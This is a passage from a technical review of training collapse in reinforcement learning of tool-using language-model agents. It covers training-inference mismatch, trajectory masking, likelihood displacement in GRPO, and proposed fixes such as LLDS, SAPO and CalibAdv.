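*LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), which summarizes the ByteDance post and related work, explains why tools might make the mismatch worse. The two engines disagree most about low-probability tokens. The inference engine may sample a token to which it gives a probability near zero, while the training engine gives the same token a probability orders of magnitude lower. Unfamiliar tool output leads the policy to sample more such tokens, which increases the mismatch and eventually makes the gradients explode. The early steps are the same as in the SimpleTIR explanation, but here the difference between the engines causes the explosion.

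A formula from Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, partly supports the claim about low-probability tokens. They write the training engine's probability for a token divided by the inference engine's as

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $p$ is the training engine's probability for the sampled token, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the engines in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The same $\varepsilon$ moves the ratio much further from 1 for an improbable token than for a probable one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 1.65 for one with a probability of 0.001.

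However, the effect levels off quickly. At a probability of 0.1 the ratio is already 1.58, so a plausible word with that probability is almost as exposed as a nonsense token. Extremely improbable tokens would be much worse only if $\varepsilon$ itself were larger for them. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly varied with the model's uncertainty, but they measured uncertainty as $1-p$, which is close to 1 for every improbable token. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether $\varepsilon$ differs between tokens with probabilities of one in ten and one in a million.

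They did find some very large values of $\varepsilon$ in a mixture-of-experts model, where the engines often selected different experts. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the values stayed close to zero. Qwen3-14B-Base is dense, so differences in expert selection can't explain the four failed runs with tools.

The other part of the argument is that tool output makes low-probability tokens more common. In a January blog post, Microsoft (2026) reports that the reference policy often assigns substantially lower probability to contexts after tool calls, and argues that this can increase training variance without showing up in average entropy or reward. That fits the argument, but an improbable context doesn't necessarily make the policy's next tokens improbable.

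The most direct evidence would be a comparison of the mismatch in first turns and in turns that follow tool output. Lu states the link but does not report this comparison. Liu and colleagues have revised their original post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of figures. Claims based on a summary of the original therefore need some caution.

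Lu does report that the mismatch depends strongly on the graphics processor. The table gives the average difference in log probability between the engines, a common measure of the mismatch:

| Processor | Average difference |
|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 |

According to Lu, a run that collapses on L20 processors can become stable immediately when it resumes from a checkpoint on H20 processors. Liu and colleagues' failed runs used L20s. Switching processors doesn't change the questions, the tools or the algorithm, so if the switch repeatedly stabilized runs, that would be good evidence that the mismatch contributes to collapse. It wouldn't show that tool output had increased the mismatch.

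Tool use can also cause a mismatch unrelated to rounding. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* describes software that converts the model's tokens into text to look for a tool call, then converts the extended conversation back into tokens for the next turn. The tokens usually come back unchanged, but not always. Suppose the policy wrote "inradius" as "in" and "radius", and the software turned it into "inr" and "adius". The text is the same, but the trainer computes a gradient for tokens the policy never sampled, which may be very improbable. Hugging Face lists occasional loss spikes as a symptom. The error can occur at every turn, so it could easily be mistaken for an effect of unfamiliar tool output. Keeping the original tokens throughout prevents this error.

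### Correcting individual tokens

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by $k$. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.00001, its weight drops to 0.01. This suppresses the tokens Lu describes. But if the training engine's probability is higher, the correction increases the weight, and a few tokens can dominate the update.

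Li and Liu (2025) describe this as a choice between bias and variance. Without a correction, the updates can push the model towards the wrong solution, but too much variance can stop learning. Yu and colleagues calculated how large the variance could get in a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning. Their upper limit on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as high with exact correction as without correction.

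Practical methods therefore limit the weights:

- Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues introduced, caps $k$ at a constant. Their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that this stabilises training even when the inference engine stores its numbers at much lower precision.
- IcePop drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a range, typically 0.5 to 5 according to Lu.
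- Yu and colleagues' own method caps the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. The cap is tighter for confident tokens, whose ratios should hardly move. It had the best average score of the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models and five mathematics benchmarks.

All of these methods correct for the probability of each token given its context, but not for the probability of reaching that context. In a multi-turn trajectory, a strange turn 2 may lead to a turn 4 that the training engine's version of the policy would almost never have reached, even if every ratio in turn 4 is close to 1.

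### Correcting whole trajectories

A full correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens the policy wrote in the trajectory. The product excludes tool tokens because the policy didn't sample them. Small differences compound over a long trajectory. With 1,000 tokens at a ratio of 0.99 each, the product is 0.00004, and the trajectory contributes almost nothing to the update. If each ratio is 1.01, the product is about 21,000.

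There are two ways to handle very large products. Truncation reduces the weight to a cap but keeps the trajectory, while masking removes the trajectory completely. Lu reports that masking worked better in experiments, stabilising training and raising the score above its pre-collapse peak.

Either way, a fixed limit on the product affects long trajectories more. A ratio of 1.01 per token gives a product of only 2.7 after 100 tokens, but the product keeps growing with length. An agent that uses tools over many turns could therefore lose much more data than one that answers at once, even if the engines agree equally well on each token.

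Geometric masking avoids this by taking the geometric mean of the ratios, which for 1,000 tokens is the thousandth root of the product. This gives 0.99 in the first example and 1.01 in the second, whatever the length of the trajectory. But the mean can hide a single extreme token. If one token has a ratio of 0.001 and the other 999 have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 0.993, which is closer to 1 than the 0.99 in the first example.

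Another option is to add up a measure of disagreement that is never negative and rises steeply for extreme ratios. One such measure, K3, equals $(k-1)-\log k$ for each token.

| Ratios of 1,000 tokens | Product | Geometric mean | Sum of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| All 1.01 | 21,000 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| One at 0.001, the rest at 1 | 0.001 | 0.993 | 5.9 |

Only the K3 sum clearly separates the trajectory with one extreme token from the other two. If rare but severe disagreements cause the collapse, a mask based on K3 should work better than one based on the geometric mean. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests masks of this kind, which reject a whole trajectory when its total disagreement passes a threshold. It follows *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Yingru Li, Jiacai Liu and others.

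Liu and colleagues report that the training library verl added geometric masking in October 2025 and that it resolved a training crash there. They also say that DeepSeek adopted it for its V3.2 model.

As Lu describes it, DeepSeek's version masks a trajectory only if its advantage is negative and its tokens have become, on average, much less probable under the current policy than under the old one. Successful trajectories always stay in the update. The reasoning is that they still move the policy in a useful direction, while failed trajectories that the policy is now unlikely to generate mostly add noise.

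As with the void-turn filter, if training becomes more stable, the reason could simply be fewer negative advantages and not a smaller mismatch.

### Removing the mismatch

Another approach is to make the two engines agree exactly. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the vLLM and TorchTitan teams trained Qwen3 1.7B with inference and training calculations that matched to the last bit. Lu reports that exact agreement made learning faster and more stable and raised rewards, but slowed the system by a factor of about 2.4.

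*Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) compared several precision settings and found that training failed exactly when the training and inference engines effectively used different ones. A training engine that computes more accurately than the inference engine can therefore still make training worse.

The strongest evidence that the mismatch can cause collapse comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly, and compares it with ordinary vLLM. The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so the importance ratio and its clipping had no effect.

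A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model improved at first with vLLM but began to deteriorate after step 280, whereas it kept improving with VeXact.

| Inference engine | Final training reward | Final validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact. The comparison changes only the inference engine, so it shows that the mismatch alone can cause collapse.

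The experiments used mathematics problems and no tools, so they don't show how much of the collapse in tool use comes from the mismatch. They do show that a run can fail in this way without tool output or multiple turns. But Xue and colleagues' single-turn run stayed stable for about 800 updates. If it also used separate inference and training engines, as most such systems do, an ordinary mismatch doesn't always make a run collapse within that time. Using a tool over several turns might increase the mismatch, or might cause a collapse in some other way.

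In a second set of experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and four mini-batches. With VeXact, its training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, the result depended on where the old probabilities in the importance ratio came from:

- When the training engine recomputed them, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665.
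- When they came directly from vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 but didn't collapse completely.

VeXact remained stable with other random seeds too, which makes an unlucky run an unlikely explanation.

With recomputation, the reward started falling well before the gradient spike, so the spike could not have started the decline. The same was true of the Bandit run in *RAGEN*.

Taking the old probabilities from vLLM corrects the denominator of the ratio, but the gradient still improves the training engine's version of the policy, while vLLM's version generates the next batch. In the first ten steps of a run on simple word problems, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage. With VeXact, all moved in the right direction. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from this problem and argue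 that the real objective is to improve the inference engine's policy.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* then used VeXact to judge the corrections. The combination of truncating individual token ratios and rejecting trajectories with a large total mismatch came closest to the VeXact run. The choice between K3 and a simple log ratio for the rejection made little difference, possibly because truncation had already dealt with some of the extreme tokens.

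Rejecting trajectories worked better when the ratio used measured disagreement between the engines under the same weights than when it measured how far the current policy had moved from the one that sampled them. This suggests that the two problems need different corrections.

### Whether the mismatch grows during training

Rounding errors are present from the first step, so they don't by themselves explain why a run goes well for hundreds of steps before it collapses. *Beyond Precision* (February 2026) argues that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's current weights, rather than being a fixed numerical error, and that smaller updates can suppress it. The paper therefore recommends scheduling the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates. On this account, training partly causes the mismatch, and large updates could increase it, which then distorts later updates.

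Li, Zhou and Lan separate two sources of mismatch. For a sampled token, the difference in log probability is

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical difference}}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the training engine's probability with the weights that the inference engine used. The policy lag arises when the trainer has updated its weights but the inference engine still samples with old ones. This is common in large systems for training agents, which sample and train at the same time to avoid waiting.

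The experiments trained small Qwen3 models, without tools, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The numerical difference between the sampling and training software stayed roughly constant, but the lag grew because each biased update moved the trainer further from the old weights and made the next update more biased. One experiment on the 0.6-billion-parameter model compared an inference engine that stored its numbers in 8 bits with one that kept its original weights throughout the 40 training steps.

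| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit numbers | Accuracy with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Subtracting the average gradient bias | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with up-to-date weights in the inference engine and ordinary precision reached 46.5 percent. Subtracting the average bias was therefore enough to undo the effect of the 8-bit numbers, but old weights did far more damage, which no correction fully repaired.

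If the inference engine loaded new weights before every batch, the on-policy runs of Liu and colleagues had no policy lag, only the numerical difference. According to Li, Zhou and Lan, that difference should stay nearly constant. The VeXact comparison suggests that even a constant bias can gradually push the weights in the wrong direction. The difference might also grow later in training, as *Beyond Precision* implies, and runs of 40 steps that stop before any collapse can't rule that out.

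In mixture-of-experts models, the inference engine's randomness adds to the problem because the engine can calculate different probabilities each time it processes the same text. Lu describes the KAT-Coder team's work on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where runs crashed after 60 to 80 steps with either source of the old probabilities. Training stayed stable when the team had the inference engine calculate each probability eight times and averaged the results. This supports the view that noise in the probabilities can be enough to cause a crash, although a dense model such as Qwen3-14B-Base should have much less noise.

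Deng and colleagues raise the separate objection that the mismatch doesn't explain why PPO stays comparatively stable in tool-use training while GRPO collapses. Both algorithms can run on the same pair of engines, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

The bias term that Li, Zhou and Lan describe is one possible answer. It is proportional to the average advantage in a given context. PPO subtracts its value network's estimate for each context, so if the estimates are good, this average should be close to zero. GRPO subtracts only the average for the whole question, which leaves a negative average advantage in contexts that usually lead to failure. The same mismatch could then do more harm under GRPO. PPO's protection would also depend on how well its value network works, which may be why PPO still collapsed in some of the *RAGEN* runs.

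## December 2025 to spring 2026: falling likelihood in search agents

GRPO collapses sooner than PPO on the same search task, which rounding differences between sampling and training software don't easily explain. In December 2025, Deng and colleagues looked for the cause in GRPO's own updates and found that these updates can lower the probability of correct responses, which training is supposed to raise. The policy becomes less confident, its gradients grow, and the larger gradients lower the probabilities further.

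To measure the fall, they compare the probability of the same text before and after training. If $y_t$ is the policy's text in turn $t$ of a correct response, the change is

$$\Delta_t=\ln\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid\text{context})-\ln\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid\text{context})$$

The context includes the question, the earlier turns and any tool outputs, but the probabilities of the tool outputs are left out of the calculation. Adding $\Delta_t$ over all turns gives the change for the whole response. Likelihood displacement means this change is negative. Deng and colleagues call their version "lazy" because it also covers correct responses whose probability barely rises.

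In the ICML 2026 abstract, Deng and colleagues report that the likelihood of incorrect responses falls too. Probabilities sum to 1, so if both kinds of response become less probable, other text must become more probable. Some of that text may be nonsense that the policy rarely wrote before.

### How failed attempts can make a correct one less likely

Training on one token affects others because they share parameters. Suppose an update changes only the last layer's weight matrix, which turns the vector $h$ at each position into logits. If token $b$ has the advantage $\hat A_b$, the log probability of token $a$ at another position changes by roughly

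$$\Delta\log P(a)\approx\eta\,\hat A_b\,\langle e_a-p_a,\;e_b-p_b\rangle\,\langle h_a,h_b\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the policy's distributions at the two positions. The list $e_a$ has a 1 for token $a$ and a 0 for every other token, so $e_a-p_a$ is the policy's prediction error. Angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

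The theorem by Deng and colleagues sums such products over pairs of tokens from the sampled responses. Failed attempts can lower the probability of a correct response under two conditions:

- The policy gives the failed attempts a low probability, which makes their prediction errors large.
- The failed and correct attempts have similar vectors $h$ inside the network, so a penalty on one carries over to the other.

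Similarity between attempts isn't enough on its own to make likelihood fall. If two of five attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one has −0.82. When all five begin with the same words, the rewards and penalties on those words cancel exactly, so any fall has to come from places where the attempts differ.

Suppose the policy gives three words probabilities of 0.699, 0.3 and 0.001 at one position. A correct attempt used the second word, and a failed attempt used the third. Penalising the third word raises the logits of the other two in proportion to their probabilities. The first word's logit rises most, so the second word becomes less probable even though a correct attempt used it.

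Before multiplying by the advantages, the direct reward on the second word is about 3.5 times as strong as this side effect, so a net fall requires several such penalties, which long failed attempts can supply. Deng and colleagues use an objective that weights every token in the group equally, so a long failure counts for more than a short success. Xue and colleagues instead average within each trajectory first, which removes this effect of length.

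If the correct word had a probability of 0.9, the same penalty would make it more probable. A policy is therefore protected only while its confidence stays high. Deng and colleagues call the feedback that follows when confidence falls a "death spiral".

### Three phases

Deng and colleagues studied this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with nearly the same set-up as Search-R1. They divide the run into three phases:

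1. **Stagnation.** The reward rises, but the probability of correct responses hardly changes.
2. **Steady decay.** From about step 60, correct responses become slowly less probable. The reward keeps rising and the gradient norm stays stable.
3. **Acceleration.** From about step 120, their probability drops sharply and the gradient norm explodes.

In the third phase, the reward starts to fall before the gradient explodes, as it did in the Bandit run in *RAGEN* and the vLLM run without tools. Something other than the explosion therefore starts the decline, although the explosion may complete the run's failure.

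A separate experiment shows that single updates cause part of the fall. Deng and colleagues took checkpoints of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and sampled eight attempts for each of 50 training questions. They kept the questions with both correct and incorrect attempts and made one GRPO update per question, restoring the checkpoint after each one. At checkpoints between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct responses less probable for more than half of the questions. A drifting importance ratio can't explain this result, because each question got only one update.

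Both conditions of the theorem also held. After step 80, incorrect responses were consistently less probable than correct ones, and many shared a good first search with a correct attempt. Response length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant while entropy rose, so longer trajectories and more searching are unlikely explanations.

The spiral continues only while some groups contain both successes and failures, so it ends once every attempt fails in the same way. *CIGPO* (2026) reports this outcome in a GRPO run on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. At step 200, every attempt broke the required format and received the minimum reward of −2, so the policy-gradient loss was zero.

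### Text written before the first search

Deng and colleagues also found that, on the first 50 training questions, a response's negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text, rose with each additional round of search. This held for instruction-tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The result fits the claim that unfamiliar tool output makes the policy's later text less probable. But questions that take more searches may also be harder, and a hard question can make the next turn less predictable whatever the search engine returns. Length also affects the measure if it sums over tokens instead of averaging. A cleaner test would keep the question and the number of searches fixed and vary only the wording of the passages.

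The off-distribution explanation fits the comparison of first and second turns less well. At the start of training, the second turn was less probable than the first, as expected if the passages were unfamiliar. But the first turn's probability fell faster, dropping below the second's around step 110 and collapsing after step 120. The policy writes its first turn before any search, so the context contains no tool output that could have caused this decline.

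Deng and colleagues attribute the falling likelihood to GRPO giving every turn in an attempt the same advantage. They counted the first search in a failed attempt as correct if it returned the same documents as the search in a successful one. The share of failed attempts with a correct first search rose to about 50 percent by step 110 and 60 percent by step 140, so GRPO increasingly penalised good searches for later mistakes.

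In one example, the question is who won the 2015 grand final of the NRL, Australia's rugby league. Two attempts ran almost the same search and received nearly the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland". Because the checker requires an exact match, the second attempt earned no reward, and its search received the same penalty as its shortened answer.

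In this account, tool output can still do harm, but less directly. Unfamiliar passages may cause mistakes in later turns, and the shared advantage then penalises the first turn for those mistakes. A shortened name has the same effect without any unfamiliar text.

The sources differ on when the nonsense begins. In another example from Deng and colleagues, the model is asked to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham* and fills its first turn with nonsense before searching. In the four-turn trajectory that Xue and colleagues plotted, the first turn was normal and the last was the worst. Wu and colleagues found garbled text mostly in the last search round, which fits a drift that builds up over several turns. They also suggest that late rounds may be unstable because fewer attempts reach them, which leaves the policy with less training data for those rounds.

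Collapse doesn't seem to require several rounds of tool output either. Deng and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter base model searched only once per question and still collapsed. Two methods that Wu and colleagues tested avoided collapse while averaging 1 and 1.28 searches, but they also reward individual turns, so their stability may have nothing to do with how little they searched.

### PPO as a test of the cause

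Deng and colleagues' argument against the mismatch and improbable tokens as causes depends on PPO being comparatively stable. They take the claim about PPO from Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 results and didn't test it themselves.

Later experiments contradict the claim, at least for longer runs. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO on a similar search task. Between steps 250 and 300 of one run, the advantages from the value network became highly variable and the share of valid searches collapsed. The gradient norm then exploded and the success rate fell. PPO's average performance over three runs on Natural Questions and HotpotQA also peaked and then dropped sharply.

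Collapse therefore does not require a shared advantage, although sharing may still explain why GRPO usually fails earlier. When an attempt goes well after its first search but later fails, PPO's value network can estimate a high value at that point, so the search receives little of the penalty. This depends on good estimates, and in the failed run they became erratic just as training broke down.

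### A search engine that writes its own results

*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents without a search engine. A second language model answers each of the agent's queries with five short documents. Deng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both cite it as a case of training collapse. If such agents collapse even when a language model writes the search results, text not written by a language model can't be the only cause.

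The argument is weak, however, because text from one model can still be improbable for another. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator to write more like a real search engine. They also gave it the correct answer to each question, so its documents could contain facts that the policy could not predict.

Training also exposed the policy to more and more useless documents. If $i$ is the current step and $m$ the total number of steps, the probability of a deliberately unhelpful result is

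$$p_i=p_s+\frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_e-p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities. Halfway through training, only a third of the planned increase has taken place, so most of the deterioration comes late. A collapse in the second half could then be due to worse results and not to GRPO.

It is also uncertain how common collapse was in this set-up. Sun and colleagues used REINFORCE by default, and they left out a format reward because the model consistently wrote well-formed responses.

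The simulator would allow a much better test, because before fine-tuning its documents differed noticeably in style from real search results. One could train two agents with the same facts, giving one documents in the simulator's own style and the other documents in a search engine's style. One could then check which style is more probable under the policy and compare how often the two agents collapse.

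### Rising and falling entropy

In the runs by Deng and colleagues, entropy rose slowly at first and then sharply just before training collapsed. The July 2025 report on SimpleTIR instead listed entropy collapse among the symptoms.

Wu and colleagues saw entropy rise and then fall within the same runs. It rose when their models began writing garbled mixtures of letters and symbols, and fell later when the models repeated a single word or symbol. The pattern was clearest in the third and fourth search rounds. The July report may therefore describe a later stage of the same failure, although agents that write code may also fail differently.

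The probabilities of the sampled tokens kept falling as entropy fell, which is odd because lower entropy normally comes with more probable tokens. A growing mismatch between the sampling and training software could explain this. So could the averaging method, because the average probability can fall while the average surprise also falls.

### A penalty on lost likelihood

The remedy that Deng and colleagues propose, called LLDS, penalises the policy when good responses become less probable. For each token, let $d$ be the drop in log probability since the policy sampled it. The penalty works as follows:

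1. Select the responses with an advantage of zero or more.
2. In each turn of these responses, add up $d$ over all tokens.
3. If the total shows that the turn has not become less probable, leave the turn alone.
4. Otherwise, add up $d$ for only those tokens that became less probable.
5. Average over all tokens in the selected responses, multiply by a weight $\lambda$ and add the result to the GRPO loss.

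In symbols, the penalty before weighting is

$$L_{\text{LLDS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_k d_{i,t,k}>0\Big]\sum_k\max(0,d_{i,t,k})$$

where $i$ is the response, $t$ the turn, $k$ the token and $N$ the number of tokens in the selected responses. If three tokens in a turn have drops of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the total is 0.3 and the turn contributes 0.4. If the second value is −0.5, the turn as a whole has become more probable and contributes nothing.

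At the first update on a new batch, no probability has changed yet, so the LLDS penalty has no effect. Deng and colleagues split each batch of 512 into two mini-batches of 256. With one pass over the data, LLDS can act only on the second update. It would do nothing in a strictly on-policy run, and Liu and colleagues saw some of those runs explode too.

On the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, training without the penalty collapsed near step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse only to about step 220, while a weight of 0.2 prevented it throughout the 500 steps that Deng and colleagues plotted. Standard GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four Qwen2.5 models, and LLDS kept all four stable.

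The scores below are averages over seven question-answering datasets and give the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The GRPO scores come from Search-R1, where Jin and colleagues used the last stable checkpoint. The gains are therefore partly because LLDS runs could train for longer. On the larger base model, LLDS also beat the 0.431 that Jin and colleagues reached with PPO.

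The smaller base model gained least because it still searched only once per question. A variant of LLDS that at first protects the final answer less than the rest of the response raised the model's average to more than two searches per question and its score to 0.440. Ordinary LLDS had already prevented collapse, so this improvement has more to do with how the model searches.

The results show that preventing a loss of likelihood can stabilise training, but they don't prove that this loss was the original cause of the instability. The penalty keeps the probabilities of good responses near their values at sampling, which could also counteract damage from the training-inference mismatch or from a few very large gradients.

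In an independent test by Wu and colleagues, LLDS prevented collapse on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and raised the average F1 score on Qwen2.5-7B from 49.15 to 54.70. Qwen2.5-3B, however, never began to improve during training. They suspect that the penalty kept the model from exploring. Since Deng and colleagues trained models of this size successfully, the outcome probably depends on the training data and settings.

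### Penalising drift from the old policy

In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the training failure to gradients that become too small. In their GRPO run, the importance ratios stayed near 1 at first and then fell sharply. Entropy rose and later collapsed, and the reward fell.

In their explanation, tokens in successful attempts get less gradient weight as their probability drops below its value at sampling. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005, its importance ratio is 0.01 and its gradient keeps only 1 percent of its weight, just when restoring that probability matters most.

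This doesn't contradict the reports of exploding gradients. In the same batch, other ratios can rise and strengthen the penalty on bad tokens.

Their method, SAPO, adds a term to the objective for tokens with a positive advantage and a ratio below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\gamma\,\mathbf 1[\rho<\tau,\ \hat A>0]\,\log\rho$$

The weight $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 1. The gradient of $\log\rho$ doesn't shrink with the ratio. For a token with a ratio of 0.01 and an advantage of 1.22, the weight is about 0.012 on the ordinary GRPO gradient and 0.1 on SAPO's term.

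SAPO and LLDS are nearly the same remedy, although the groups behind them disagree about whether gradients vanish or explode. When the ratio $\rho$ is below 1, $-\log\rho$ equals the drop $d$ that LLDS penalises. Apart from differences in averaging, SAPO with a threshold of 1 is LLDS without the whole-turn check and with zero-advantage responses excluded. Deng and colleagues tested a version of LLDS that checks only individual tokens. When they trained the smaller base model on Natural Questions alone, this version scored 0.321, compared with 0.332 for the version that checks whole turns and 0.303 for GRPO.

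On the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, SAPO reached an average exact match of 0.442, which Li and colleagues compare with Search-R1's 0.336. Their ablation is a fairer comparison because all its runs lasted 300 steps and used the same reward. In the ablation, GRPO scored 0.388 and SAPO 0.429. An unconditional penalty on drift scored 0.398, and applying the penalty only to ratios below the threshold raised the score to 0.417, so most of the gain came from choosing where the penalty applies.

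Their explanation of why agents suffer more than ordinary models is less convincing. They argue that the product of all ratios in a trajectory shrinks exponentially as the policy writes more tool calls. But GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, not by the product. Moreover, the ratio of a token sampled from the old policy averages exactly 1 under any fixed new policy:

$$\sum_c\pi_{\text{old}}(c)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c)}=\sum_c\pi_\theta(c)=1$$

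A lasting fall in the average must have another cause, such as earlier updates on the same samples or a mismatch between the sampling and training software.

### Recalibrated negative advantages

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues traced the collapse to penalties that are too strong and are often applied to the wrong turns. Their method, CalibAdv, changes the advantages directly, whereas LLDS and SAPO try to undo the effects afterwards.

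For each question, CalibAdv collects the documents that the best successful attempts retrieved. It multiplies a search's negative advantage by $1-c$, where $c$ is the share of the search's results that appear in this collection. If two of three results appear there, an advantage of −0.82 becomes −0.27. Repeated searches keep the full penalty, so the policy gains nothing by sending the same good query again.

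The collection is an imperfect guide to whether a search was helpful. Another language model judged 83 percent of searches helpful when all their documents were in the collection, compared with 17 percent when none were. Human judges put the 83 percent figure at 89 percent.

Wu and colleagues added the method's three changes one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. They first removed the reasoning marker from the loss, and the last change they made was to add the rewards that balance the penalties on final answers. They counted an output as nearly nonsensical if its perplexity was above 50.

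| Training run | Average F1 | Nearly nonsensical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 49.15 | Run collapsed |
| Marker left out of the loss | 52.63 | 7.37% |
| Smaller penalties on useful searches added | 56.25 | 6.66% |
| Larger rewards on final answers added | 56.70 | 0.00% |

The smallest change was enough to get the model through all 205 steps. A fixed formatting marker, which is neither tool output nor reasoning, played a large part in the collapse. It appears in both successes and failures, so it constantly receives conflicting signals. Clipping affected two of the marker's tokens 5,486 and 5,433 times, and the next most affected token 102 times.

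Removing the marker from the loss didn't stop the language from deteriorating. Only balancing rewards and penalties eliminated the nearly nonsensical outputs. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, Wu and colleagues used balancing without the other two changes and varied its strength. Smaller rewards led to worse language and eventually to collapse, while larger ones kept training stable but lowered the scores. This is good evidence that the balance matters, because the experiment changed nothing about the search results.

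Much of the benefit may come from penalising less overall, and knowing which searches were useful may matter less. When Wu and colleagues halved every penalty on an intermediate turn, the average F1 was 55.1, compared with 56.7 for the complete method.

### Turn-level correction for old samples

Li and colleagues developed SORL after their PPO runs failed, and they consider the reuse of old samples the main problem. Partway through one of those runs, some importance ratios were extremely large and others extremely small. Xue and colleagues had blamed such ratios for the gradient spikes but had not published the distribution of the ratios.

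For PPO, SORL replaces the ratio of each token with the geometric mean of the ratios in its turn:

$$\rho^{\text{turn}}_k=\Big(\prod_{t\in\text{turn }k}\rho_t\Big)^{1/n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of tokens in turn $k$. In a turn of 100 tokens, one token with a ratio of 100 and 99 tokens with a ratio of 1 give a turn ratio of only 1.05. If a single extreme token would otherwise cause a spike, the spike disappears.

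This change greatly reduced the gradient norm, but spikes of 1,000 to 2,000 remained, and the success rate dropped sharply when they occurred. Extreme single-token ratios therefore explain only part of the instability.

SORL's second component measures how much the clipped tokens would have contributed to the update. If the norm of this contribution exceeds 1, the trainer divides the whole gradient by it, so a batch with many outdated samples produces a smaller step. With both components, PPO remained stable on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It also remained stable with smaller mini-batches, where the later updates use more outdated samples.

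The GRPO version of SORL uses only the second component, which, like a cap on the gradient norm, can only make the steps smaller. In a comparison on Natural Questions, standard GRPO collapsed and the SORL version didn't. Its policy stayed much closer to its starting point than under standard GRPO. A lower learning rate might have stabilised training in the same way.

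## June to November 2026: broken tool-call format and misplaced credit

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which a few tokens became far too probable and the policy wrote them in place of usable tool calls. This is almost the opposite of the problem in most of the explanations so far, which concern text to which the policy assigns low probability.

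These were control tokens, which give a conversation its structure. One marks the start of a tool call, another its end, and a third the end of the message. If the policy opens a tool call and immediately ends the message, the software has nothing to run.

### How the format broke down

Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on only 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The model has to call several tools to carry out a user's requests and follow-ups, and some tasks lack a necessary function or detail. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it left the simulated system in the right state and its calls matched the reference solution, and 0 otherwise.

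The reward of the Qwen2.5 model dropped suddenly, and its divergence from the reference model rose and stayed high. Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs into four classes:

| Class | Content of the output |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | A complete call in the required format |
| Healthy response | Ordinary text with a proper ending and no tool markers |
| Polluted text | Stray or unfinished tool markers mixed into the output |
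| Collapsed | Almost nothing but markers, such as one that opens a call followed by one that ends the message |

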